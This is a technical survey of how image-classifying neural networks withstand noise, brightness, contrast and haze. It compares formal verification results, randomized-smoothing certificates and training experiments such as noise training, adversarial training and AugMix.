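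A gap of that size is not unusual for a picture with 1,024 pixels. The √d rule predicts a factor of about 32 for a network that has learned nothing specific about brightness, and the Airbus network may be one. The study can't show whether it is, because its lowest noise limit is 0.05, or about 13 grey levels on the 0 to 255 scale, and its highest brightness limit is 0.5. Many of the 325 pictures may already fail at much weaker noise.

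### Worst-case noise is a poor guide to the camera

Elboher and colleagues call it "somehow reassuring" that the network handles brightness and contrast better than noise, because engineers can partly control noise from the camera by filtering it, studying the camera and tracking its quality over time. But outdoor brightness and contrast depend on the weather, the time of day and the scenery, whose endless combinations nobody can fully predict.

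Marabou searched for the most harmful noise pattern within the limit, which a camera sensor would almost never produce by chance, so the argument wrongly equates the noise in the proofs with camera noise. Elboher and colleagues did not test random noise, and their 829 counterexamples at 0.1 are very little evidence of how often the network would misclassify a grainy picture.

Shrinking the pictures further protects the network from noise. If each of the 1,024 pixels is the average of a block of 7 × 7 original pixels, independent noise drops to a seventh of its strength, while brightness and contrast stay the same. The paper doesn't specify the shrinking method, but any form of averaging would have a similar effect.

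An engineer can learn more about camera noise from the proofs than from the counterexamples. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.012 stays within 0.05 on all 1,024 pixels about 95% of the time. Before the sevenfold reduction in picture size, the equivalent noise has a standard deviation of about 0.086, slightly more than the mildest noise in ImageNet-C. For the 235 pictures with a proof at 0.05, at least 95% of copies with this noise must keep their label. But no proof in the study covers impulse noise, which Elboher and colleagues mention as a typical sensor fault. A single pixel that turns from black to white changes by 1, five times the largest noise limit, though averaging would also weaken a fault in one original pixel.

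Verifiers can also treat noise as random instead of assuming the worst case. *Introducing DECOMON* (Ducoffe, 2025), a talk by one of the Airbus researchers on the study, describes certificates that do this. They can be about 1.8 or 3.5 times as strong as worst-case certificates, with at least 99.99% confidence. This would bring the noise results closer to the noise a real camera produces, but with a small chance of error.

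### What the brightness and contrast proofs cover

Marabou proved that 1,073 of 1,097 pictures keep their label under every uniform brightness shift up to 0.1. This result is reassuring and useful regardless of how the network handles noise.

Because the brightness shifts are not clipped, the proofs don't cover the loss of detail where pixels in a real overexposed picture reach white, and some of the counterexamples at a shift of 0.5 may be pictures that no camera could produce. Both problems also arise with higher contrast, where a factor of 1.9 would raise a white pixel to 1.67.

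The encoding could include clipping with only two extra ReLU neurons per pixel, or 2,048 in all, and Marabou already handles ReLU neurons. The clipped value would be ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which is 0 when x is below 0, x when x is between 0 and 1, and 1 when x is above 1.

Checking brightness changes alone doesn't really need a verifier, since the network can classify every shifted copy of a picture, with clipping applied. The verifier is more useful for brightness changes combined with noise.

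Real light is also rarely uniform. A shadow across half of a vehicle darkens some pixels and leaves others unchanged, so a proof for uniform shifts doesn't cover it. A proof for noise covers it only if the shadow darkens no pixel by more than the proof's limit, and there are only 14 such proofs at a limit of 0.1.

The definition of failure also counts an aircraft classified as "vehicle" the same as a person classified as "negative", although missing a person on the runway is presumably far worse. For a safety case, engineers would want separate results for the dangerous misclassifications.

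### Larger networks get proofs for much smaller changes

Some of the same Airbus researchers have worked on a larger network that draws a box around the runway during landing. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) uses colour pictures of 256 × 256 pixels, which have 192 times as many input values as the taxiing pictures. The network has about 900,000 ReLU neurons, going by its published layer sizes. Cohen and colleagues selected 40 synthetic pictures of one airport in clear weather and asked whether the predicted box would keep enough overlap with the true one. The area the two boxes share had to stay at least half of the area they cover together.

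They used CROWN rather than Marabou. CROWN encloses the network's possible outputs between linear limits. It is faster, but its only possible results are "stable" and "possibly unstable". They handled noise, brightness and contrast separately.

| Change | Strength | Share proved stable |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case noise | 0.0004 | 97.2% |
| Worst-case noise | 0.0008 | 27.8% |
| Brightness | 0.004 | 94.4% |
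| Brightness | 0.008 | 66.7% |
| Contrast | 0.01 | 82.5% |
| Contrast | 0.03 | 38.1% |

If the pixels run from 0 to 1, noise of 0.0004 is a tenth of one grey level, too little to appear in an ordinary image file, and a brightness change of 0.004 is a single grey level. Noise again has the lowest limits, about a tenth of those for brightness, but it's unclear from these results how much of the gap comes from the network and how much from the method used to compute the limits. On the same network, Cohen and colleagues proved 97.2% of the pictures stable at noise of 0.0004, but could prove only 8.3% stable with a cruder method.

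Other recent work uses small networks or small images. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm for a Spatial Use Case* (2025) applies Marabou to networks with one layer of 10 neurons, and every query returns a definite answer. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) studies changes of camera perspective and includes a classifier that detects whether a runway is visible. Its images are 32 × 32 pixels, the same size as the Airbus taxiing images, because verification methods still can't handle much larger ones.

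## Other proofs and certificates

Other methods also guarantee robustness to much larger changes of brightness or contrast than of noise, on networks for traffic signs, small photographs and ImageNet pictures. How much larger depends heavily on the method, because a certificate is only a lower bound on the robust radius, and a crude calculation can give a tiny certificate for a robust network.

### Two numbers instead of 3,072

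Mohapatra and colleagues built their inserted layer into a tool called Semantify-NN. For brightness and contrast, the layer computes

new pixel = clip((1 + contrast) × x + brightness)

The formula changes contrast by scaling pixel values relative to black, so raising the contrast also brightens the picture. Existing verifiers can handle the clipping because it can be written using only ReLU operations. Unlike the Airbus proofs, these certificates also cover pictures in which some pixels have reached pure white.

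Mohapatra and colleagues compared the layer with a shortcut that calculates how much each pixel can vary under the change, then uses the verifier to seek a proof against worst-case noise of that size. For a 32 × 32 colour picture, this replaces one or two numbers with 3,072 values that can vary independently. The shortcut therefore fails if any noise pattern of that size could change the classifier's answer, even if no brightness shift can.

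They plotted their results for brightness and contrast and put those for lightness, a closely related change, in a table. A lightness change is a clipped brightness shift for a grey pixel, but it also fades a coloured pixel towards white or black. The table gives averages over 200 test pictures.

| Network | Certificate from shortcut | Certificate with layer | With layer and splitting | Smallest failure found |
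|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 0.00043 | 0.047 | 0.244 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.00096 | 0.080 | 0.273 | 0.303 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 0.0025 | 0.134 | 0.332 | 0.365 |

The certificate for the first network grew 567-fold, although the network and the images stayed the same. Anyone who saw only the first value, about a ninth of a grey level, would have thought the network extremely fragile.

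Mohapatra and colleagues put the gain from the layer alone at two to three orders of magnitude. For lightness, the gains are 54 to 109 times, at or below the bottom of that range. Splitting raises them to between 133 and 567 times.

Splitting means dividing the range of lightness into short intervals and certifying each one separately. The verifiers in these experiments replace each curved step in the network with straight-line limits, which fit more closely over a short interval. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that such a verifier can't certify a set of pictures in one pass without also certifying every blend of them. This has little effect on brightness and contrast certificates, because a blend of two brightened copies is also a brightened copy, apart from clipping. Rotation is harder to certify in one pass, because a blend of two rotated copies of a handwritten 3 can look like an 8. On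 one CIFAR-10 network, the rotation certificate was 0.006 degrees without splitting and 14.81 degrees with it.

The shortcut's figures are noise certificates, but they give little information about how well the networks withstand noise. Mohapatra and colleagues did not report the smallest noise that causes a failure, so the true noise radii could be much larger than the certificates. The lightness tests used one randomly chosen wrong class per picture, so a lightness certificate rules out a switch to that class but not necessarily to the others.

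### More robust to noise, less robust to haze

*DeepCert* covers haze, contrast and blur. Haze of strength ε blends each pixel with a fixed haze colour in proportions 1 − ε and ε, which scales contrast about that colour by 1 − ε. The change that *DeepCert* calls contrast increases contrast, multiplying it about mid-grey by 1/(1 − ε) and clipping the result, so ε = 0.5 doubles the contrast. These experiments therefore treat low contrast as "haze".

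Six networks sorted 32 × 32 pictures of German speed-limit signs into seven classes. The network with the highest accuracy on clean pictures, 98.8%, was also the most accurate under haze up to a strength of about 0.7. Beyond that, a network with 98.4% accuracy on clean pictures did better than the first, as it also did under raised contrast. One of the simpler networks did relatively well under haze but poorly under raised contrast. On CIFAR-10, convolutional networks were more accurate than simpler ones in most conditions but less accurate under heavy blur.

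These comparisons come from testing, which guarantees nothing between the tested strengths. *DeepCert* gives formal proofs only for haze and worst-case noise, using Marabou, the verifier from the Airbus study. For the traffic signs, the proofs cover 30 pictures of one sign and the two smallest networks, 1A and 1B. For CIFAR-10, they cover haze on another 30 pictures and the two smallest networks trained for that task. The table shows the six traffic-sign pictures with published results:

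| Picture | Noise radius, 1A | Noise radius, 1B | Haze radius, 1A | Haze radius, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.623 | 0.525 |
| 52 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.830 | 0.654 |
| 114 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.764 | 0.713 |
| 47 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.592 | 0.752 |
| 15 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.760 | 0.810 |

On pictures 4 and 52, network 1A has the smaller noise radius but withstands more haze. (The text of *DeepCert* describes picture 52 the opposite way, contradicting its figures.) On picture 114, the noise radii are equal, but 1A withstands twice as much haze. An engineer who chose between these networks by noise radius could pick the one that fails in lighter haze.

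The noise radii are too coarse to show how far apart the networks are. Every value in the table fits the midpoint of a search step 1/256 (about 0.004) wide. If the search used such steps, the two noise radii on picture 4 could be just below and just above 0.004, and the four ties could hide small differences. The haze radii differ by at least 0.05, which is many steps.

Every haze radius in the table is at least 65 times the noise radius for the same picture and network. The scales differ because haze of 0.5 moves each pixel halfway to the haze colour, while noise of 0.5 can change its value by up to 0.5. Even so, most of these haze settings would change a picture drastically, while noise of 0.01 changes each pixel by less than three grey levels.

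Testing and proof gave the same haze radius for all 30 traffic signs but disagreed on one CIFAR-10 picture of a truck. Marabou found that a network with 49% accuracy mistook the truck for a car at a haze strength of 0.0723. The network still made this mistake at 0.15, was right again at 0.18, and made a different mistake at 0.365. Testing found only the mistake at 0.365. Its search started at 0.5 and halved the remaining range each time, so it would have tried 0.25 next. The network was evidently right at that strength, so the search never tried lower strengths.

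### Checking every picture a file can hold

Mohapatra and colleagues argue that nobody can enumerate all brightness or contrast changes, because the settings are continuous. Pei, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, avoid this problem by relying on image files storing pixel values as whole numbers. If two settings give the same file after rounding, their tool, VeriVis, needs to check only one of them.

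For brightness shifts of up to 100 grey levels in either direction, 200 settings are enough. Contrast requires more. VeriVis changes contrast by multiplying every grey level by the same factor, which leaves black unchanged. A factor matters only when it takes some grey level n to another level m, so the fractions m/n cover all the cases. Pei and colleagues count 32,512 settings for factors between 0.5 and 2. This is close to the number of fractions in that range if equal ones, such as 1/2 and 2/4, are counted separately, so VeriVis may have checked some pictures more than once.

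If no setting changes the answer, this proves that the network is robust on every file that the change can produce from the picture, including clipped ones. Unlike Semantify-NN's certificates, the proof does not cover values between grey levels, but a camera that delivers ordinary image files never produces them. The amount of computation depends on the number of settings, and the network's internal structure doesn't matter. Pei and colleagues could therefore check full-size ImageNet networks and commercial recognition services that they could reach only over the internet. They did not test noise because it has far too many settings for this approach.

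They report the average number of settings per picture that change the network's answer from the one it gave on the original. Dividing this by the total number of settings gives a failure rate. The table shows the average rate across six ImageNet networks and the lowest and highest of the six.

| Change | Range | Average failure rate | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±100 grey levels | 17% | 11%, 22% |
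| Contrast | factor 0.5 to 2 | 17% | 10%, 26% |
| Moving the picture | up to 10 pixels | 18% | 5%, 49% |
| Rotation | ±2 degrees | 14% | 5%, 27% |
| Covering a small area | any position | 8% | 3%, 14% |
| Slanting (shear) | ±0.01 | 6% | 0%, 25% |
| Resizing | ±1% | 5% | 0%, 19% |
| Average smoothing | windows of 2 to 10 pixels | 42% | 19%, 67% |
| Mirroring | three directions | 51% | 40%, 70% |

Three other local filters had average rates between 46% and 50%.

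Brightness and contrast changes have about the same failure rate, although contrast changes can move a pixel by up to 0.5 and brightness changes by up to 0.39 (100 grey levels). But each rate comes from only ten pictures and doesn't show how the failures are spread among them. An average of 17% could mean that every picture fails at about one setting in six, or that one or two pictures fail at nearly all settings and the rest never do.

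Pei and colleagues plotted brightness failures for only one picture, and the harmful shifts on it followed no obvious pattern. A search guided by the network's gradients, a common way to look for failures, missed most of them. In the largest gap they measured, checking every setting found 64.8 times as many brightness failures as the gradient-guided search. Like the example of the truck in the haze, this is a reason to check every setting when there are few enough.

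### Certificates from random copies

Random smoothing also works with large networks, and it can handle noise as well as brightness and contrast. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, adapted it to changes such as brightness. For a brightness certificate, the method has five steps:

1. Choose how widely the random shifts should spread, for example with a standard deviation of τ = 0.4.
2. Make many copies of the picture, each with its own random brightness shift. Li and colleagues used 100,000.
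3. Run the network on every copy and take the most common label as the answer. This voting procedure is a new classifier, called the smoothed classifier.
4. From the votes, calculate a lower limit p on the winning label's true share, in this case with 99.9% confidence.
5. If p is above one half, the certified radius is τ × Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

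With τ = 0.4 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.51.

The method works because a picture already brightened by b produces copies whose shifts centre on b instead of 0. If b is small compared with τ, the two sets of copies overlap heavily, and the vote can't change much. In the worst case, the winner's share falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − b/τ). In the same example, a shift of 0.4 would lower the share to 61% at worst, which is still a majority.

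This argument requires two changes in a row to have the same effect as one change with a different setting, just as shifts of 0.1 and 0.2 add up to a shift of 0.3. Clipping breaks this rule, and Li and colleagues leave it out, so their certificates don't strictly apply to a photograph with overexposed areas. The certificates also cover only the smoothed classifier, not the original network run once. Computing one for an ImageNet picture took about 200 to 2,000 seconds.

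Li and colleagues first trained their networks on altered pictures. The table shows the share of 500 test pictures that the smoothed classifiers got right with a certificate for the whole range. It also shows the accuracy of ordinary networks at the most harmful setting a search found. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

| Pictures and range | Certified, brightness | Certified, brightness and contrast | Ordinary network, unaltered | Ordinary network, brightness | Ordinary network, brightness and contrast |
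|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±0.5 | 98.2% | 97.6% | 98.6% | 96.6% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ±0.4 | 87.0% | 82.4% | 88.6% | 42.6% | 9.6% |
| ImageNet, ±0.4 | 70.0% | 61.4% | 74.4% | 18.4% | 0.0% |

The ordinary ImageNet network lost most of its accuracy under brightness changes alone, although brightness was the easiest corruption for ResNet-50 in ImageNet-C. The search includes darkening by up to 0.4, which ImageNet-C does not test, and a single harmful setting anywhere in the range counts as a failure. The high certified figures therefore depend on the special training and the voting, and are not evidence that ordinary networks tolerate the same range.

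Li and colleagues also compared their method with Semantify-NN on MNIST. They reported that Semantify-NN certified at most 74% of images for brightness changes of ±0.5 with contrast changes of only ±0.05, but unlike their method, Semantify-NN accounts for clipping in its certificates.

### A gap between brightness and contrast that comes partly from the formula

On ImageNet, Li and colleagues also certified brightness and contrast separately, with three different spreads for the random changes:

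| Spread | Certified, brightness ±0.4 | Certified, contrast factor 0.6 to 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70.2% | 58.4% |
| 0.4 | 70.0% | 63.6% |
| 0.5 | 67.6% | 65.0% |

Contrast looks like the greater threat partly because its certificates require more agreement among the copies, so the two columns are not directly comparable. With a spread of 0.4, a certificate for brightness needs 84% of the copies to agree, while a certificate for a 40% loss of contrast needs 99.4% by Li and colleagues' formula. Contrast factors multiply, so the method measures them on a logarithmic scale, where a factor of 0.6 lies 0.51 from no change. This alone would raise the requirement to 90%. The rest of the increase comes from the formula, which is designed for brightness and contrast together and reduces the vote share as a precaution before calculating the radius.

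A method that treats contrast by itself leaves almost no gap between brightness and contrast. In *General Lipschitz*, Korzh, Pautov and colleagues (2023) calculate limits on how fast the vote share can change as the setting changes, then add them up along the path from the original picture to the altered one. For the same two ranges on ImageNet, they certified 69% of pictures for brightness and 68% for contrast. The networks and test pictures may differ from those of Li and colleagues, but the result suggests that much of the gap in the earlier work came from its method of calculation.

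Korzh and colleagues also ran *GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022), a method designed for changes without a simple formula, such as zoom blur. It trains a second network to imitate the change and certifies the imitation, so the guarantee extends to the real change only if the imitation is accurate enough. GSmooth certified 67% of pictures for both brightness and contrast. It certified none for Gaussian blur, but the methods of Korzh and Li certified 59%, so the GSmooth result alone could wrongly suggest that blur defeats the classifier completely.

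### Noise under the same method

Smoothing certifies robustness to noise by adding independent Gaussian noise to every pixel value of each copy. The radius formula stays the same, but the radius now limits the Euclidean length of the whole noise pattern. With a spread of 0.4 and a 90% vote, the radius is again 0.51.

For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, that is a very weak guarantee. If noise moves every value up or down by the same amount, that amount can be at most 0.51/388 = 0.0013, or a third of a grey level. The same vote on brightened copies guarantees the prediction against a brightness shift of up to 0.51, or about 130 grey levels. This 388-fold difference comes from the number of pixel values and applies to any network. In practice the gap is probably larger, because a network is unlikely to get 90% agreement on copies with noise of 0.4, which is slightly stronger than ImageNet-C's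 highest severity.

Li and colleagues did not report certificates for noise alone, but they added a little of it to some combinations of changes. These are their results on CIFAR-10:

| Allowed changes | Certified and correct | Correct after a search for failures |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation ±10 degrees | 70.6% | 76.4% |
| Rotation and brightness ±0.1 | 70.2% | 76.0% |
| Rotation, brightness and noise of length 0.05 | 64.2% | 71.2% |

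Allowing brightness shifts of up to 25 grey levels lowered certified accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. Allowing the noise as well lowered it by another 6.0 points, although a length of 0.05 spread over 3,072 values is a root-mean-square change of less than a quarter of a grey level. The search for failures shows a similar drop, so the certificate probably isn't the only cause of the loss. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Li and colleagues may have trained a separate network for each combination, and the true robust share could be anywhere between the two columns.

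On ImageNet, adding noise of the same length to rotations of up to 30 degrees and brightness shifts of up to 0.2 lowered certified accuracy only from 26.8% to 26.6%. Spread over an image's 150,528 values, though, that noise amounts to about a thirtieth of a grey level per value.

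## Training experiments: what helps against noise can hurt contrast

The networks that Li and colleagues certified for brightness and contrast had trained on altered pictures. Such training can also change whether noise, brightness or contrast does the most harm. If researchers train the same type of network twice and change only the training pictures, any difference in what the two networks tolerate comes from the training or from chance. This makes such experiments better evidence about causes than comparisons between finished networks that differ in many ways.

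The main result of the training experiments is that training on noise makes a network much more accurate on noisy pictures but often less accurate on pictures with low contrast or fog.

### Slow and fast patterns in a picture

The usual explanation for this trade-off is spatial frequency, which is how quickly a pattern alternates between light and dark across a picture. The table shows the result of adding each of three patterns to a row of eight pixels that all start at 0.5.

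| Added pattern | Resulting row | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| No wave (frequency 0) | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | uniformly lighter |
| One wave across the row | 0.60, 0.57, 0.50, 0.43, 0.40, 0.43, 0.50, 0.57 | soft shadow |
| Four waves across the row | 0.60, 0.40, 0.60, 0.40, 0.60, 0.40, 0.60, 0.40 | fine stripes |

Any row of pixels is a sum of such waves, and a calculation called the Fourier transform finds the strength of each one. In a whole picture, the waves also have a direction.

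A brightness shift changes only frequency 0. Scaling contrast about the picture's average leaves frequency 0 unchanged and multiplies every other frequency by the same factor, so the change it makes has the same mix of frequencies as the picture. In photographs, low frequencies are much stronger than high ones, so losing contrast mainly changes low frequencies. Random noise adds the same amount at every frequency on average, which makes it a high-frequency change by comparison.

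In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) showed that networks can use both slow and fast waves. They trained and tested ImageNet networks on pictures with most frequencies removed. When only slow waves remained, the pictures looked like blobs of colour, but accuracy was still above 30%. When only fast waves remained, people could see almost nothing, yet accuracy reached about 50%. Fine detail helps to classify clean photographs, so ordinary training does not discourage a network from using it. But this detail is faint, and noise easily hides it.

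### Testing one frequency at a time

Yin and colleagues tested which frequencies affect a network most by adding the same single wave to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures and recording the error rate. They repeated this for every frequency and direction, then plotted the error rates as a square map with the lowest frequencies in the centre. Every wave had a Euclidean length of 4, or a root-mean-square change of 0.125 in each colour channel, so differences across the map come from frequency, not the size of the change.

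They compared three kinds of training:

- ordinary training
- noise training, which adds Gaussian noise to every training picture, here with σ drawn at random between 0 and 0.1
- adversarial training, in which an algorithm keeps searching for worst-case noise that fools the current network, and the network learns from the pictures it finds

The ordinary network made many errors except at the lowest frequencies. The other two networks made far fewer errors at high frequencies but slightly more at the very lowest. When Yin and colleagues restricted random noise to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of the others.

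Adversarial training also changed which noise patterns were most harmful. These patterns were spread over all frequencies for the ordinary network, but were mostly low-frequency waves for the adversarially trained one.

The frequency of an image change can matter much more than its size. On ImageNet, some single waves that changed the images by a root-mean-square of about 0.11 raised an ordinary ResNet-50's error rate above 90%, although people could still recognise the pictures. ImageNet-C's brightness shifts are mostly larger, but they raise ResNet-50's error rate by only 8 percentage points on average.

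In another experiment, Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network without added noise, but with a filter at its input that let only low frequencies through. Accuracy on shot noise rose from 67.7% to 74.5%, while accuracy on low contrast fell from 82.3% to 69.2%. The filter also lowered accuracy on clean pictures by about 4 points, too little to explain the 13-point loss on contrast. Reliance on low frequencies is therefore probably one cause of the trade-off.

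On ImageNet, the opposite filter, which removed only the very lowest frequencies, raised accuracy from 44.5% to 49.1% on low contrast and from 57.2% to 64.6% on fog, but lowered it from 44.9% to 39.8% on Gaussian noise.

This filter also removes the picture's average brightness, so a uniform brightness shift doesn't affect the network behind it. Brightening still lowered that network's accuracy by 5.8 points, compared with 6.5 points for the ordinary network. Most of the harm from ImageNet-C's brightening therefore seems to come from clipping and altered colours rather than from the shift itself.

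Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, produced the same trade-off in another way. During training, they penalised differences between neighbouring values in the output of the network's first layer:

penalty = λ × (sum of the absolute differences between horizontal and vertical neighbours)

With λ = 0.00001, the first layer's output became smoother and reacted less to noise, even though the network had not trained on noisy images. On a subset of ImageNet with 100 categories, the average error over all corruptions fell from 40.9% to 35.9%. But errors rose on brightness, contrast and fog, and the error on clean images rose from 11.8% to 14.8%.

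### Contrast becomes the greater threat

The table gives Yin and colleagues' accuracy figures for the small-picture version of the benchmark, averaged over the five severities.

| Training | Clean | Shot noise | Contrast | Fog | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 67.7% | 82.3% | 90.0% | 94.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.7% | 92.3% | 57.0% | 71.9% | 92.4% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 82.8% | 77.0% | 72.6% | 87.1% |

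Noise harms the ordinary network more than contrast loss does, but it harms the noise-trained network far less than contrast loss does. Brightness changes do the least harm to all three networks.

Ford and colleagues had reported the loss on contrast first, with results for each severity:

| Contrast severity | Ordinary | Adversarial | Noise, σ up to 0.1 | Noise, σ up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
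| 1 | 94.73% | 86.65% | 90.51% | 76.45% |
| 2 | 94.22% | 84.59% | 77.12% | 50.71% |
| 3 | 93.67% | 82.09% | 63.71% | 36.49% |
| 4 | 92.51% | 76.40% | 43.74% | 25.96% |
| 5 | 85.66% | 55.29% | 19.36% | 17.98% |

At the most severe contrast setting, adversarial training cut accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29%, and noise training cut it to below 20%, where guessing would give 10%. Stronger training noise did more harm at every severity, as expected if the noise is the cause. It also lowered accuracy on shot noise, from 91.8% after training with σ up to 0.1 to 84.6% with σ up to 0.4, probably because the noise in this benchmark is much weaker than 0.4.

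How much adversarial training appears to hurt depends heavily on the ordinary network used for comparison. The adversarially trained network averaged 77.0% on contrast in both papers, but the ordinary network averaged 92.2% in Ford and colleagues' paper and 82.3% in Yin and colleagues'. The loss is therefore about 15 points in the first paper and 5 in the second. Noise training lost at least 25 points in both.

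Noise training shows the same pattern on ImageNet. When Yin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with noise of σ up to 0.4, its accuracy rose from 44.9% to 69.6% on Gaussian noise but fell from 44.5% to 35.8% on contrast and from 57.2% to 47.4% on fog.

File compression can hide this trade-off. The public ImageNet-C pictures are JPEG files, but researchers can also apply the corruptions themselves and feed the pictures to the network uncompressed. Ford and colleagues tested an Inception v3 network both ways, with these average accuracies:

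| Pictures | Noise, ordinary training | Noise, noise training | Contrast, ordinary training | Contrast, noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 40.3% | 67.5% | 45.2% | 39.0% |
| Public JPEG files | 36.6% | 40.3% | 35.9% | 35.8% |

On uncompressed pictures, noise training raised accuracy by 27 points under Gaussian noise and lowered it by 6 points under reduced contrast. On the JPEG files, the gain was less than 4 points and the loss almost disappeared. Compression lowered accuracy on low-contrast pictures by about 9 points for the ordinary network and 3 for the noise-trained one. Noise training may therefore help with compression artefacts in low-contrast pictures, a benefit that happens to cancel the loss in accuracy.

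A network trained on noisy images can still misclassify many new ones. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise of σ = 0.15 until it classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly. On new images with the same level of noise, it was right only 77.5% of the time.

### Why frequency is only part of the explanation

On CIFAR-10, noise training lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on brightened pictures and by 2.6 on clean ones, so it made the network slightly less accurate overall but not especially weak against brightness shifts. This counts against the idea that reliance on low frequencies makes a network vulnerable to every low-frequency change. If it did, noise training should reduce robustness to brightness shifts most, because they have the lowest frequency of all.

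Yin and colleagues found a clearer exception when they trained a network on what they call fog noise. They measured how strongly the benchmark's fog changes each frequency, then added random noise with the same strengths to the training pictures. Accuracy on fog fell at every severity, dropping from 74.29% to 46.26% at the most severe, although the training should have helped if frequency alone mattered. The network did become more robust to single low-frequency waves, as intended.

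Yin and colleagues suggest that slow waves are harder to ignore because they carry most of a photograph's content. A network can learn to disregard fast waves without losing much information, but if it disregards slow ones it loses much of the object.

Saikia and colleagues got a better result with a different low-frequency change. They took a network trained on a mixture of alterations and trained it further on pictures with altered contrast. Errors fell on fog, frost and brightness, while the error on clean pictures stayed at 11.8%. Errors also fell on some kinds of noise but rose on blur. Training on a low-frequency change can therefore help with other low-frequency corruptions, depending on how that change affects the picture.

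Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022), in *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, added single waves of all frequencies to AugMix, a training method that makes several randomly altered copies of a picture and blends them with the original. For waves of Euclidean length 2, the average error on CIFAR-10 fell from 28% to 9%, and the error for the most harmful wave fell from 83% to 15%. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, accuracy rose by more than ten points on several of the most severe corruptions. The exceptions were contrast and impulse noise, where the added waves made the network noticeably worse, so robustness to waves of every frequency does not guarantee robustness to low contrast.

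The strength of the object's pattern may matter as much as its frequency. Training on added noise, whether fast or slow, teaches a network to ignore weak variation between pixels, and low contrast and fog reduce the object itself to weak variation. If a picture's pixels have a standard deviation of 0.25, the most severe contrast setting for small pictures reduces it to 0.0375. That is well below 0.1, the largest noise σ in Yin and colleagues' training, so the network may treat what is left of the object as noise.

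This idea would explain why fog noise made fog worse and why training on weak contrast helped. It would also explain why brightness shifts did no special harm, since they leave the differences between pixels intact apart from clipping. The experiments don't test the idea directly, and the results with the low-frequency filter show that frequency matters too.

The handwritten-digit network that did not follow Ford and colleagues' linear rule seems to have learned from adversarial training to turn each pixel black or white according to a threshold, which removes small changes completely. But with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3, it classified 78.2% of images correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Such a threshold would also fail if a loss of contrast put the ink and the paper on the same side of it.

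Normalising each colour channel before the picture enters the network would avoid most of the loss on plain contrast changes, which are reversible. It wouldn't solve the problem for fog, which also adds its own pattern.

### Varied training can improve both

Yin and colleagues also tested AutoAugment, a mix of image changes that an earlier search chose to raise accuracy on clean photographs. They first removed its brightness and contrast operations, because the benchmark includes those changes. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 67.7% to 78.3% on shot noise, from 82.3% to 95.3% on contrast and from 94.9% to 96.4% on brightness. Of the 15 corruptions, only pixelation became more harmful.

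The gain on contrast may not come purely from transfer to an unfamiliar change. AugMix takes its operations from AutoAugment, including one that stretches contrast automatically and one that evens out the distribution of grey levels. If Yin and colleagues kept both in their version, the network was still trained on many images with altered contrast.

In another experiment, they trained networks on all but one of the available corruptions and tested each network on the one left out. Accuracy was 90.2% on contrast and 93.4% on shot noise, both well above the ordinary network's. The network tested on shot noise had still trained on several other kinds of noise, so its success is consistent with Geirhos and colleagues' finding that training on one noise fails to prepare a network for another.

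Saikia and colleagues list results for several ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-C. The table converts their ratios to AlexNet into approximate error rates:

| Training | Clean | Gaussian noise | Contrast | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 32.2% |
| Adversarial | 46.2% | 80.6% | 94.7% | 58.8% |
| Speckle noise | 24.2% | 45.2% | 59.7% | 32.2% |
| First on a larger ImageNet | 22.4% | 54.0% | 45.2% | 29.9% |
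| AugMix | 22.5% | 59.4% | 48.6% | 30.5% |
| DeepAugment | 23.3% | 43.4% | 52.0% | 28.8% |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 24.2% | 40.8% | 40.9% | 29.4% |
| Two specialised networks | 22.7% | 31.9% | 29.9% | 26.6% |

Rusak and colleagues (2020) trained a network on speckle noise, which is random noise that grows in proportion to a pixel's value. This training lowered the error rate on Gaussian noise by about 26 points and left the error rates on contrast and brightness changes almost the same. However, the benchmark images were JPEG files, on which Ford and colleagues' noise-trained network also showed almost no loss on contrast. A loss on contrast might still appear with uncompressed images.

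DeepAugment alters training images by passing them through image-processing networks whose weights have been randomly changed. It helped more with noise than with contrast, while AugMix helped about equally with both. Using the two methods together brought the error rates for noise and contrast to about 41% each. Contrast changes are at least as harmful as noise for four of the eight networks in the table, and brightness changes are the least harmful of the three for all eight.

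On ImageNet, adversarial training nearly doubled the network's error on clean pictures. Noise added 34 points to that error, compared with 47 for the ordinary network, but the adversarially trained network still had the higher total error on noisy pictures. Lower contrast added 48 points to its error and 37 to the ordinary network's.

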